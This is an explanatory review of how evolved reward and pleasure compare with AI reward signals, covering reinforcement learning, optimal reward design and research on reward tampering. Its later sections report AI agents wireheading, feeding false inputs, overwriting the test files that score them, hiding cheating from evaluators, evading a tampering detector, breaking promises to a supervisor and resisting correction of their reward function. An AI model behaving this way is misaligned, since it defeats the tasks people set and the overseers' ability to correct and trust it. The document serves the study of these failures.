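# What evolved pleasure and reward can teach about making AI reward signals hard to tamper with

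## Reward signals, fitness and the ways a signal can be exploited

A reward signal is the internal quantity from which an agent learns what to repeat. Animals have such signals in their brains. When an action leads to food, warmth or sex, the signal rises and the animal becomes more likely to repeat the action. The part of the signal that the animal feels as pleasure or displeasure is the hedonic signal. An animal's reward signal stands in for fitness, which natural selection in effect maximises. Fitness means the expected number of surviving offspring, or the growth rate of a lineage. Engineers also give artificial agents a reward signal, usually a number that a program computes, to stand in for whatever the designer wants.

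Designers use a reward signal when they cannot watch everything an agent does. For example, an engineer building a robot to collect empty drink cans in an office does not want to follow it around and cannot specify in advance the right movement for every arrangement of desks. The engineer instead gives the robot one point for each can that lands in its bin and lets it learn the rest. The robot learns how to get points, and it may find ways to get them that leave the office no tidier.

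Animals raise the same question, since an animal that learns from pleasure could in principle find pleasure without food, mates or safety. Unlike the robot's point system, animal reward signals measure outcomes relative to expectations and peers, adjust their scale to circumstances, and rarely stay at their maximum for long. Most of the evolutionary models that derive these features explain them as aids to accurate choice or faster learning. Whether the features also protect against cheating needs separate evidence.

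### How an agent learns from reward

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for tasks that require a sequence of decisions. At each step, the environment is in some state. For a robot, this might include its position, battery charge and what its camera shows. The agent picks an action using a policy, which is a rule that maps states to actions. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is always a single number. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

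Many tasks have no natural end, and then the sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total from time t onwards, the return, is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes another interpretation of γ, in which the agent has a 1 − γ chance at every step of entering a permanent "death" state with no reward. This interpretation suits animals, which must also survive to collect future rewards.

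The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from it. Likewise, the value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking that action there. An agent does not start out with these numbers and has to estimate them. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, use a standard method for this, Q-learning. After each step the agent computes a prediction error, the difference between what it got and what it expected, where "what it got" includes the estimated value of the best action in the new state s′:

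δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

It then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new evidence, by adding αδ to Q(s, a).

Suppose the robot stands at a junction and its estimate for turning left is 4. It turns left, picks up two cans for a reward of 2, and arrives in the kitchen, where its best action has an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the outcome is worth 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. The prediction error is 6.5 − 4 = 2.5, and the new estimate for turning left is 4.25. If the same thing happens on the next trip, the error is 2.25 and the estimate rises to 4.475. Over many trips, the estimate approaches 6.5 and the error approaches zero. The robot then still turns left and still gets a reward of 2 for the cans, but its estimate no longer changes.

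The update includes r but no term for the offices or the engineer's intentions. Anything that raises r raises the estimate for the action that came before it, whether or not the engineer would approve, so nothing in the learning method stops the robot.

Textbooks assume one obstacle to tampering. They treat the calculation of reward as part of the agent's environment, because the agent must not be able to change it at will. This boundary is odd for an animal. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues divide the environment into an external part and an internal part, which consists of the animal's own bodily and neural systems except the part that learns. All of an animal's reward signals come from the internal part. The robot's points are likewise numbers in a computer that it may well carry around. Whether an agent can reach the machinery that produces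 its reward therefore depends on how the agent is built, which the mathematics does not specify.

### Why animals have reward signals at all

Natural selection could instead have produced automatons with a fixed instruction for every situation, or animals that want only offspring and treat food and sex as means to that end. Economists have used the principal-agent problem, their standard model of delegation, to explain why it produced neither. In this model, a firm's owner (the principal) sees the profits but not the daily work, while the manager (the agent) knows the daily work, so the owner writes a contract that aligns the manager's interests with the firm's. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, credits the philosopher and economist Kenneth Binmore with applying the model to biology in 1994, with natural selection as the owner and the individual animal as the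 manager.

This is a metaphor, since selection has no intentions. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, use it as shorthand for a long process of trial and error in which heritable tastes spread if their bearers leave more offspring. Selection also differs from the firm's owner in that it acts on the tastes themselves, while the owner has to take the manager's tastes as they are and offer money.

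The argument rests on who has which information. The record of thousands of generations bears on questions such as whether fatty food is good for a primate. Only the living individual can find out where the food is today. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, put this into a small model of foraging, in which an individual divides its time among several foods and chooses a place to look for each. If the chance of finding each food in each place stayed constant for long enough, selection could fix the entire pattern of behaviour and leave the individual nothing to decide. When the chances shift too quickly for that, the best arrangement is a built-in utility function over foods, together with the freedom to pick places and times. (Utility is the economists' word for the quantity that a chooser maximises. Robson and Robalino take it to exist in the brain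 as neural activity that drives choice, which makes it a reward signal in the present sense.)

Fixed instructions also take a lot of storage. Robson points out that an instruction for each pair of N options takes N(N − 1)/2 entries, whereas a utility function takes N, plus a way to compare two numbers. For 100 foods, that is 4,950 entries versus 100.

The statistical case against wanting only offspring is that an individual has too few of them to learn from. In a stable population, each couple leaves two on average. Robson and Robalino reduce the problem to two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. A is better, with an average of 5/3 offspring against 4/3 for B. An individual with no built-in preference tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more offspring, and tosses a coin if they gave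 the same number.

A beats B in the trial if A yields two and B yields one, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The two options tie if both yield two or both yield one, which also has probability 4/9, and the coin toss favors A in half of those cases. So the individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and to the worse option with probability 1/3. Its expected number of offspring after the trial is 14/9, or about 1.56. A rival born with a taste for A, which in effect pools the experience of a great many ancestors, expects 5/3, or about 1.67, without any trial. The difference compounds, and after ten generations the rival's line is about twice as large. More trials help little. With three draws of each option, the individual still picks B 21% of the time, and by then it has had more offspring than a whole lifetime usually allows.

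A cleverer animal might get around this by working out what leads to offspring instead of counting them. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that if an agent fully understands the causal and statistical structure of the world, wanting only descendants does strictly better than also liking food and sex for their own sake. No real animal comes close to that understanding. They cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and it is far easier for mutation and selection to adjust the strength of a sexual urge than to produce an animal born knowing that figure.

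Their model also explains more exactly what the built-in reward is for. An agent can accept or reject an option, such as a meal that is risky to reach, and it imperfectly estimates how much accepting would change its chance of surviving to reproduce. Accepting also carries a utility y, the pleasure of eating, and the agent accepts whenever y plus the estimated change is above zero. Suppose an animal that has only ever known plenty underestimates the danger of famine, and so estimates that the meal would lower its chances by 3 percentage points, a change of −0.03. A y of 0.05 makes it eat anyway. The best y corrects the agent's errors in close decisions, where a small push changes the choice. It does not equal the full evolutionary value of a meal, because the agent's own estimate already accounts for part of that value.

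Rayo and Robson reach a related result with a different model, in which the simplest utility function that leads an individual to the best choice consists of offspring plus an extra term for the action itself. The individual would therefore be willing to give up some expected offspring for, say, more food. The resulting choices are still the best possible given both the ancestral record and the local facts. But the extra term corrects only one set of errors in one kind of environment. Samuelson and Swinkels give the familiar example of abundant food, where old appetites conflict with what people now know about diet. Rayo and Robson point to the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and people had fewer children.

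None of this requires the animal to do much calculation. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, shows that an animal with the right utility function can adapt to options with unknown odds by following a simple rule of thumb, without forming beliefs about probabilities. The rule resembles Q-learning in that respect.

The philosopher of economics Jack Vromen (2003) argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's scenarios overlook ideas and distinctions from other evolutionary theorising, and that taking these seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. His objection bears more on how rewards evolved than on the logic of the models. The models show that, on their assumptions, rewards for intermediate goods such as food beat the two alternatives, but not that animals came to have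 such rewards for that reason. Rayo and Robson themselves allow that the arrangement may be partly a historical accident.

### A reward that differs from the goal on purpose

Robson compares an animal's utility function to the scoring system of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue could not search every line of play to the end of the game, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting position by the pieces left and their placement. Counting pieces helps such a program play better, although capturing them is not the goal of chess. But a program that learns from rewards for captures can also learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

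Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg turned this trade-off into a general method, the optimal reward framework. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start from a learning agent, a range of environments, a set of candidate reward functions and a separate measure of fitness. For each candidate r, the agent lives out a lifetime in an environment drawn from the range and learns from r alone. This produces a history h, and the fitness measure F scores that history. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score:

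r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all candidates r

The agent searches for good behaviour during its lifetime, while an outer search, which plays the part of evolution, looks for a reward that makes the agent's search go well. The optimal reward can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly, because that is one of the candidates. How much better it does has to be measured by experiment.

In one experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated bird ate far more worms when it was rewarded mostly for novelty than when it was rewarded only for eating. The bird lives on a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can see a worm only when standing on it. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. With a reward for eating alone, the bird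 ate 1.1 worms on average, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward that Singh and colleagues found, it ate 408.7. That reward gave a weight of only 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently. The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck because it planned with a faulty model of its world, which predicted worms wherever it had found them before. The reward for novelty made up for this limitation by keeping the bird moving.

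The same research shows that a useful substitute goal can become harmful just because its reward is too large. In the 2009 paper, only food adds to the agent's fitness, but the agent also needs water because it cannot eat while thirsty. Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalised thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of the others made freedom from thirst so rewarding that the agent did not eat often enough.

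A less limited agent needs less of this help. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used the same corridors but with a bird that could see the worm and plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reaching the worm could require planning up to eight steps ahead. A bird that could not plan at all behaved randomly whatever its reward, and one that planned eight or more steps ahead did best with the plain reward for eating. For birds in between, a specially chosen reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit disappears for an agent without computational limits. If they are right, the argument from animals to AI weakens as AI systems improve, because a very capable system would gain little from a reward that differs from its designer's goal and could still exploit the difference.

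A reward function can also differ from the designer's goal by mistake. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) contrasts this case, in which the designer is the limited party, with the optimal reward framework, in which the agent is the limited party and the designer departs from the goal deliberately. An engineer cannot always tell from a reward function which kind of gap it contains. The outer search over reward functions offers some protection against both, because a reward that the agent exploits leads to low fitness and is dropped, much as natural selection removes lineages whose members exploit their own rewards. But it protects only against exploits that occur in the environments the search covers. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes a way to keep improving the reward during the agent's lifetime, which at least lets the search respond to what the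 agent encounters there.

### Five ways to exploit a reward signal

Reward hacking means earning high reward in any way the designer did not intend. The term reflects the designer's point of view. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) points out that nothing has gone wrong from the agent's perspective, because it was supposed to maximise reward and it did. The result looks bad only when judged against some other goal. For AI systems that goal is the designer's, while for animals it is fitness, which no one holds as a goal. A person who uses contraception, for example, is not making a mistake by their own standards. Calling an animal's behaviour an exploit means only that it earns reward without the contribution to fitness that the reward used to track.

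The mildest exploit is pursuing a faulty proxy, where the reward process works as designed but measures the wrong thing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the usual cause, which is that a designer's preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. The can-collecting robot exploits its proxy if it takes half-full cans off people's desks. People exploit theirs when they overeat the sweet and fatty foods that were scarce for their ancestors. A more accurate reward would prevent both behaviours.

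In a loop exploit, the agent repeats a cycle of states that earns reward each time round without achieving anything. For example, the robot tips out its bin and collects the same cans again. A mouse that runs in a wheel for hours is a plausible animal counterpart. Loops are dangerous because small rewards add up. At γ = 0.99, one point every ten steps for ever is worth about 10.5 points, so an agent that has found such a cycle will pass up a bonus of 10 for finishing the job. Singh and colleagues found something similar in another simulation, in which the agent had to open a box and eat the food inside before the food escaped. Rewarding the agent for opening boxes helped it learn, but some reward functions made it open boxes so often that it did not take the time to eat.

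Input tampering leaves the reward process intact and feeds it false information. The robot could hold a photograph of a can in front of the camera that counts cans. Drinking diet soda is similar, because the sweetener activates the taste receptors that detect sugar. The computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs before it receives them, and found that reinforcement learning agents use it. Defining the goal better does not help much, because the agent can satisfy any definition that relies on the corrupted input.

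Direct tampering bypasses the inputs as well and changes the signal itself. The robot would write a large number into the memory that stores its reward. Laboratory animals come close to this when they work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain, even when they are not deprived of anything. The common name for direct tampering, "wireheading", comes from those experiments. Accurate sensors and a well-chosen goal do not protect against it, because the reward no longer depends on either. Formal accounts of tampering in artificial agents deal mainly with direct tampering and input tampering.

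Reference-point manipulation is possible only if reward is relative, meaning that it depends on how far an outcome is from some standard. Dubey and his co-authors include the term r − ρ in the reward of their simulated agents, where r is the reward from the task and ρ is an aspiration level. If ρ is 8, a task reward of 5 makes this term −3. If ρ falls to 2, the same task reward makes it +3. A robot that earned points for beating its own average from the previous week could idle for one week to earn more points the next. A person can lower their standard by seeking out weaker opponents. In the simulations, the designer fixes ρ, so the agents cannot lower it. Animals and people take their standards from past experience and the company they keep, both of which they partly control. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker's evolutionary model of happiness still favours relative reward, because it helps an individual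 tell good options from slightly better ones.

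## Reward tampering in artificial agents

A better reward function does not help if the agent can edit it or feed false input to the sensors the function relies on. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define this problem precisely in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

An agent's reward process is everything that turns events in the world into the number the agent receives as reward. It normally includes a program that calculates reward and the sensors that feed the program, and often a channel through which the user can correct it. This process produces the observed reward, which the designer hopes will match the intended reward, the one that would lead the agent to do the task. The designer is relying on certain conditions, for example that the agent leaves the program alone and does not cover the camera. An agent tampers when it causes one of those conditions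 to fail.

When a reward is badly specified, an agent can meet its conditions and still produce the wrong result, as when a can-collecting robot takes half-full cans off people's desks. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, such as editing the program that counts cans, from tampering with its inputs, such as showing the camera a photograph of cans. They accept that input tampering overlaps with ordinary exploitation of a flawed reward, since the program still runs as written and the agent only feeds it false input.

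The definition of tampering also depends on what the designer meant to allow. A robot changes what its camera sees whenever it turns around, and this is tampering only if the change goes beyond the range the designer expected. To identify tampering, someone must therefore first specify which part of the world is the reward process and which influences on it are legitimate, because a list of states, actions and rewards doesn't include this information.

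### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At every step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, which applies the program to the world's response and passes the result to the agent. The agents are based on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience.

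For an agent that maximises a reward between 0 and 1, the choice comes down to a short calculation. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and does not use it. By programming the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, it can expect at least P. By leaving the box alone, it can expect at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

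P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 by honest work switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that averages 0.9 may not switch until it is 91% sure. Success at the real task delays the switch but does not prevent it, unless honest work already earns the maximum reward.

Giving an agent a goal other than reward does not necessarily prevent tampering. In Ring and Orseau's analysis, an agent that seeks a certain series of observations can have the box produce them sooner than the world would. An agent that tries to predict its own inputs can have the box output something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it gains by ruling out theories about its environment, and a signal it programmed itself rules out very few. Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments, with proofs only where they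 could give them. Few designers want an agent that seeks only knowledge, so this exception has limited practical use.

The agent that maximises reward can also become defensive. Ring and Orseau extend the model so that the environment can alter the agent's code. If the box already delivers a reward of 1 at every step, the only remaining threat to that reward is a change to the code that keeps the box running. Under some simplifying assumptions, the agent's best behaviour is then identical to that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The agent differs from a drug user in that it needs to falsify only its reward and can keep an accurate view of everything else.

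### Why a planning agent has a reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by diagramming the causes and effects in an agent's situation. An agent has a reason to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. They therefore look for paths in the diagram that lead from an action, through the reward function, to later reward. The agent may gain from influencing the reward function if such a path exists, but has nothing to gain otherwise.

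Suppose the can-collecting robot has five hours left and collects ten cans an hour for one point each. It could also spend the first hour changing its reward program to give 1,000 points an hour whatever happens. A planning agent predicts the consequences of each plan and adds up the reward it would receive. Collecting cans for all five hours would bring 50 points, while changing the program would bring nothing in the first hour and 4,000 points over the remaining four. This calculation is correct, and a more capable robot would only be better at finding such plans.

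In symbols, an agent that makes a plan at time k tries to maximise the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

over all later times t. Here Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function at that time. The agent can raise the sum by changing the world or by changing the settings, and the user benefits only from changes to the world.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward tampering with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares. The best plan for an ordinary reward maximiser is to make the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then push them all into the goal area.

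### Judging plans by the present reward function

One remedy changes a single subscript. The agent still predicts what will happen under each plan, but it scores every future state with the reward function it has at the moment of planning:

R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. The robot now predicts that the bin will be empty at the end of the day if it changes its program. Its current reward function gives no points for an empty bin, so the plan scores 0, compared with 50 for collecting cans. The robot can predict that the new program would award 4,000 points, but it doesn't count those points when comparing the plans.

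This agent may still resist correction. Its future reward function will guide its future actions, so an agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep the function unchanged. If the engineer plans to switch the robot from cans to bottles, the robot can predict that fewer cans will reach the bin, which is a loss under its present reward function. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

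Everitt and colleagues also describe a version of the agent that does not resist correction. It plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, although it will follow whatever function it has at each later moment. It therefore has no reason to seek or prevent a change to that function. In the grid, it lets the user correct it and collects diamonds. But it also does not protect its reward function from accidental damage, and it cannot prepare for foreseeable corrections.

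The result holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's own actions. If other parties can inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The result also requires the function to score the state of the world and not its own future settings. If the agent anticipates changes to its function, a correction must not carry useful information about anything else, or the agent might provoke corrections to learn from them.

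A different approach lets the agent anticipate corrections without trying to influence them. The agent treats the intended reward as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. It then gains nothing by falsifying the evidence, just as a doctor learns nothing about a patient by altering the thermometer. However, the designer has to specify in advance how feedback relates to what the user wants, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent seeking evidence might forcibly interrogate the user.

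None of this stops the robot from using its photograph, because its current reward function, though unchanged, would still give reward for the can in the picture. To counter input tampering, Everitt and colleagues recommend Bill Hibbard's idea of applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The robot knows that it is holding a photograph, so it believes that the bin is empty and gets no reward. For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and those beliefs must be true and include the facts that matter for the task. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges the need for an accurate model of the world, but points out that an agent without one has more basic problems. For example, it might shoot itself while trying to dry its hair with a pistol.

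### Decoupled approval

These designs suit an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues looked for a remedy that works with ordinary trial-and-error learning.

In their method, a supervisor gives an action an approval score that accounts for its long-term consequences. The agent only has to pick the action with the highest approval at each step, so its discount factor is zero and it has no reason to set up chances to tamper later. It might still tamper when a chance comes up. To prevent this, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

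Suppose the robot is equally likely to choose "collect" or "tamper". The supervisor gives collecting a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but whenever the robot tampers, the channel adds 100 to any score it carries. If the robot asks about the action it takes, collecting scores 1 and tampering scores 100, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, the robot tampers half of the time whichever action it asks about, so questions about collecting bring an average score of 51 and questions about tampering an average of 50. Both averages are far too high, but they differ by 1, just as the supervisor's true scores do. Uesato and colleagues prove that the false bonus cancels out on average if it is the same whatever the agent asks about.

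That condition is strict, and Uesato and colleagues doubt that it holds in many real settings. The condition fails if tampering raises only the scores for tampering itself. In the example, questions about tampering would still average 50 while questions about collecting would average 1, so the robot would learn to tamper.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can corrupt the feedback by moving a block. The task was to collect apples and then unlock a door to reach a bigger apple. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback was ever more than 10 points from its correct value.

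| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

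The last row is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has no incentive to. Most of the improvement came from having the agent seek only immediate approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. But the approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward, which the agent could not alter. Human supervisors would make errors and would have to judge actions without ever seeing the results.

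The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separately trained agent, but once its verdict became part of the reward, the agent trained on that reward learned a form of tampering that the detector did not recognise, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) offers a way to use an imperfect monitor without creating an incentive to evade it. The monitor determines only which of a language model's parameters each update changes, and has no effect on the reward.

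### Whether trained agents want reward

Everything so far assumes that the agent aims at reward, or at something it can fake just as easily. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) denies that training by reward usually produces such an agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

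Turner describes reward as something that reshapes the agent during training. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If thoughts about reward played no part in the action, training does not strengthen them. Suppose the robot later discovers a button that delivers reward. If it has come to care about clearing rubbish, it will leave the button alone, because it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave rubbish lying around. This reasoning is the same as judging plans by the present reward function, except that the robot judges them by what it has learned to care about.

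Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Training also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training environment, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Some algorithms have been proved to end up maximising reward, but the proofs require conditions that Turner considers unrealistic, since a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

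Critics have mostly attacked the scope of the argument. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern maintained that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of future reward. Agents that do plan this way maximise predicted reward by construction. Turner grants this for AIXI but denies that any real system is heading towards it. The delusion box result therefore still applies to planners, and the dispute is over whether training produces them. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower form of Turner's claims, and its title attributes the pursuit of reward to the people who build the agent rather than to the agent itself.

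Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that training alone does not determine an agent's motives, because several kinds of motive lead to equally high reward. An agent might want reward itself, or it might want something else and earn reward so that its developers will deploy it. It might also have a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing users in another, that together produce the rewarded behaviour. They expect an agent with such a collection to do worse in unfamiliar tasks, where a reward-seeking agent can work out what would earn reward. Broad and varied training therefore favours reward-seeking, while training on a few fixed reward functions may leave the narrower motives in place.

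Training strengthens an agent's urge to raise a number in a log file only if that number feeds back into training or the agent raises it by doing the task. An agent that edits a number kept only as a record gains no influence by doing so, whatever its goals.

Language models complicate Turner's case because they are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen any thoughts about reward that this earlier training produced. Turner's essay did not analyse its effect. Turner has since accepted that the earlier training makes reward-seeking more likely, but still does not expect ordinary training to turn a model into a reward optimiser.

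### Letting a model grade itself

An agent can learn to tamper with its reward without wanting reward, if tampering is easy to discover by chance. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) let small language models set their own reward during training. They first prove that faking reward beats acting honestly under three assumptions. The highest possible reward is 1, an honest action earns at most r on average, with r below 1, and an action that fakes full reward is always available. Faking at every step is then worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. One honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Faking is better by at least 1 − r, whatever the value of γ, so an agent has most to gain from faking when it is bad at the task.

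Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Training ran for 500 rounds under each of three conditions. In the Control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's own grade was its reward. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between their results must come from the link between grade and reward.

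When Llama graded its own summaries for reward (the Selfgrade condition), its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. Inflation on summaries was still about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where grades did not affect reward, so more than half of the inflation was overconfidence that occurred without an incentive. Linking grades to reward added roughly 0.37.

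Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can learn both to tamper and to do the task. The training method may explain why Llama did not learn both. The method compares each reward with a running average of earlier ones, so once almost every grade is close to 1, there is little difference to learn from.

The experimenters gave the models control of the reward and one very simple way to abuse it. The result is evidence that models, at least of this size, quickly learn to exploit such an opportunity during training. It is weak evidence about whether a model would look for one. The training method, REINFORCE, belongs to the class that Turner's essay covers, and the result is compatible with Turner's view because high grades led to high reward, so training made high grades more common.

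### Evidence from larger language models

Large language models now hack their rewards routinely, but clear cases of tampering come mostly from experiments that make tampering easy. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of the longest task the model could handle, measured by the time the task takes people, ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

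Extracting a hidden solution is reward hacking but not necessarily tampering, because the scoring program still reads a real answer and scores it correctly. Attempts to hide the cheating are closer to tampering, since they could mislead whoever judges the result. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, though OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another testing group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The model may have noticed tests less often, or it may have put less of what it noticed into words.

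In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues gave an early demonstration of tampering in the strict sense, in which language models altered files that defined their reward. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that those files played no part in the models' training. In later experiments, models tampered with the rewards used to train them. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a coding environment in which a model, while learning from reward, overwrites the tests that determine it. The paper cautions that production systems do not typically give a model this access, and that restricting it is generally simpler than the remedy the paper studies, which is intervening on the model's internal representations. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two larger models on coding tasks, and both learned to change the test files instead of solving the problems.

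*Alignment Tampering* describes a less obvious form of reward tampering. Developers often train a reward function on people's judgements of a model's answers, so the answers can shape the function. In the cases it describes, this process reinforces an unwanted bias, such as promoting a brand, even though the model has no information that it is in training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models pursue the approval of whatever scores them by changing their beliefs about the grader. A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to follow its developers whenever the grader and developers agree. The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader wanted completed tasks at any cost and OpenAI's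 leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. If both copies follow the grader's preferences, the model is sensitive to reward in a way its developers did not intend.

They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completed tasks, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so the main effect was that believing the grader rewarded honesty made it more honest. The trend across training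 comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks.

Learning to tamper also made models more likely to follow the grader's preferences on neutral choices. Højmark and colleagues had Redwood's two models choose between two styles of code, one preferred by the grader and the other by another party. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before Redwood's training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the models had learned something broader than one way of tampering. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that models which learn to exploit rewards may go on to commit sabotage and fake agreement with their training.

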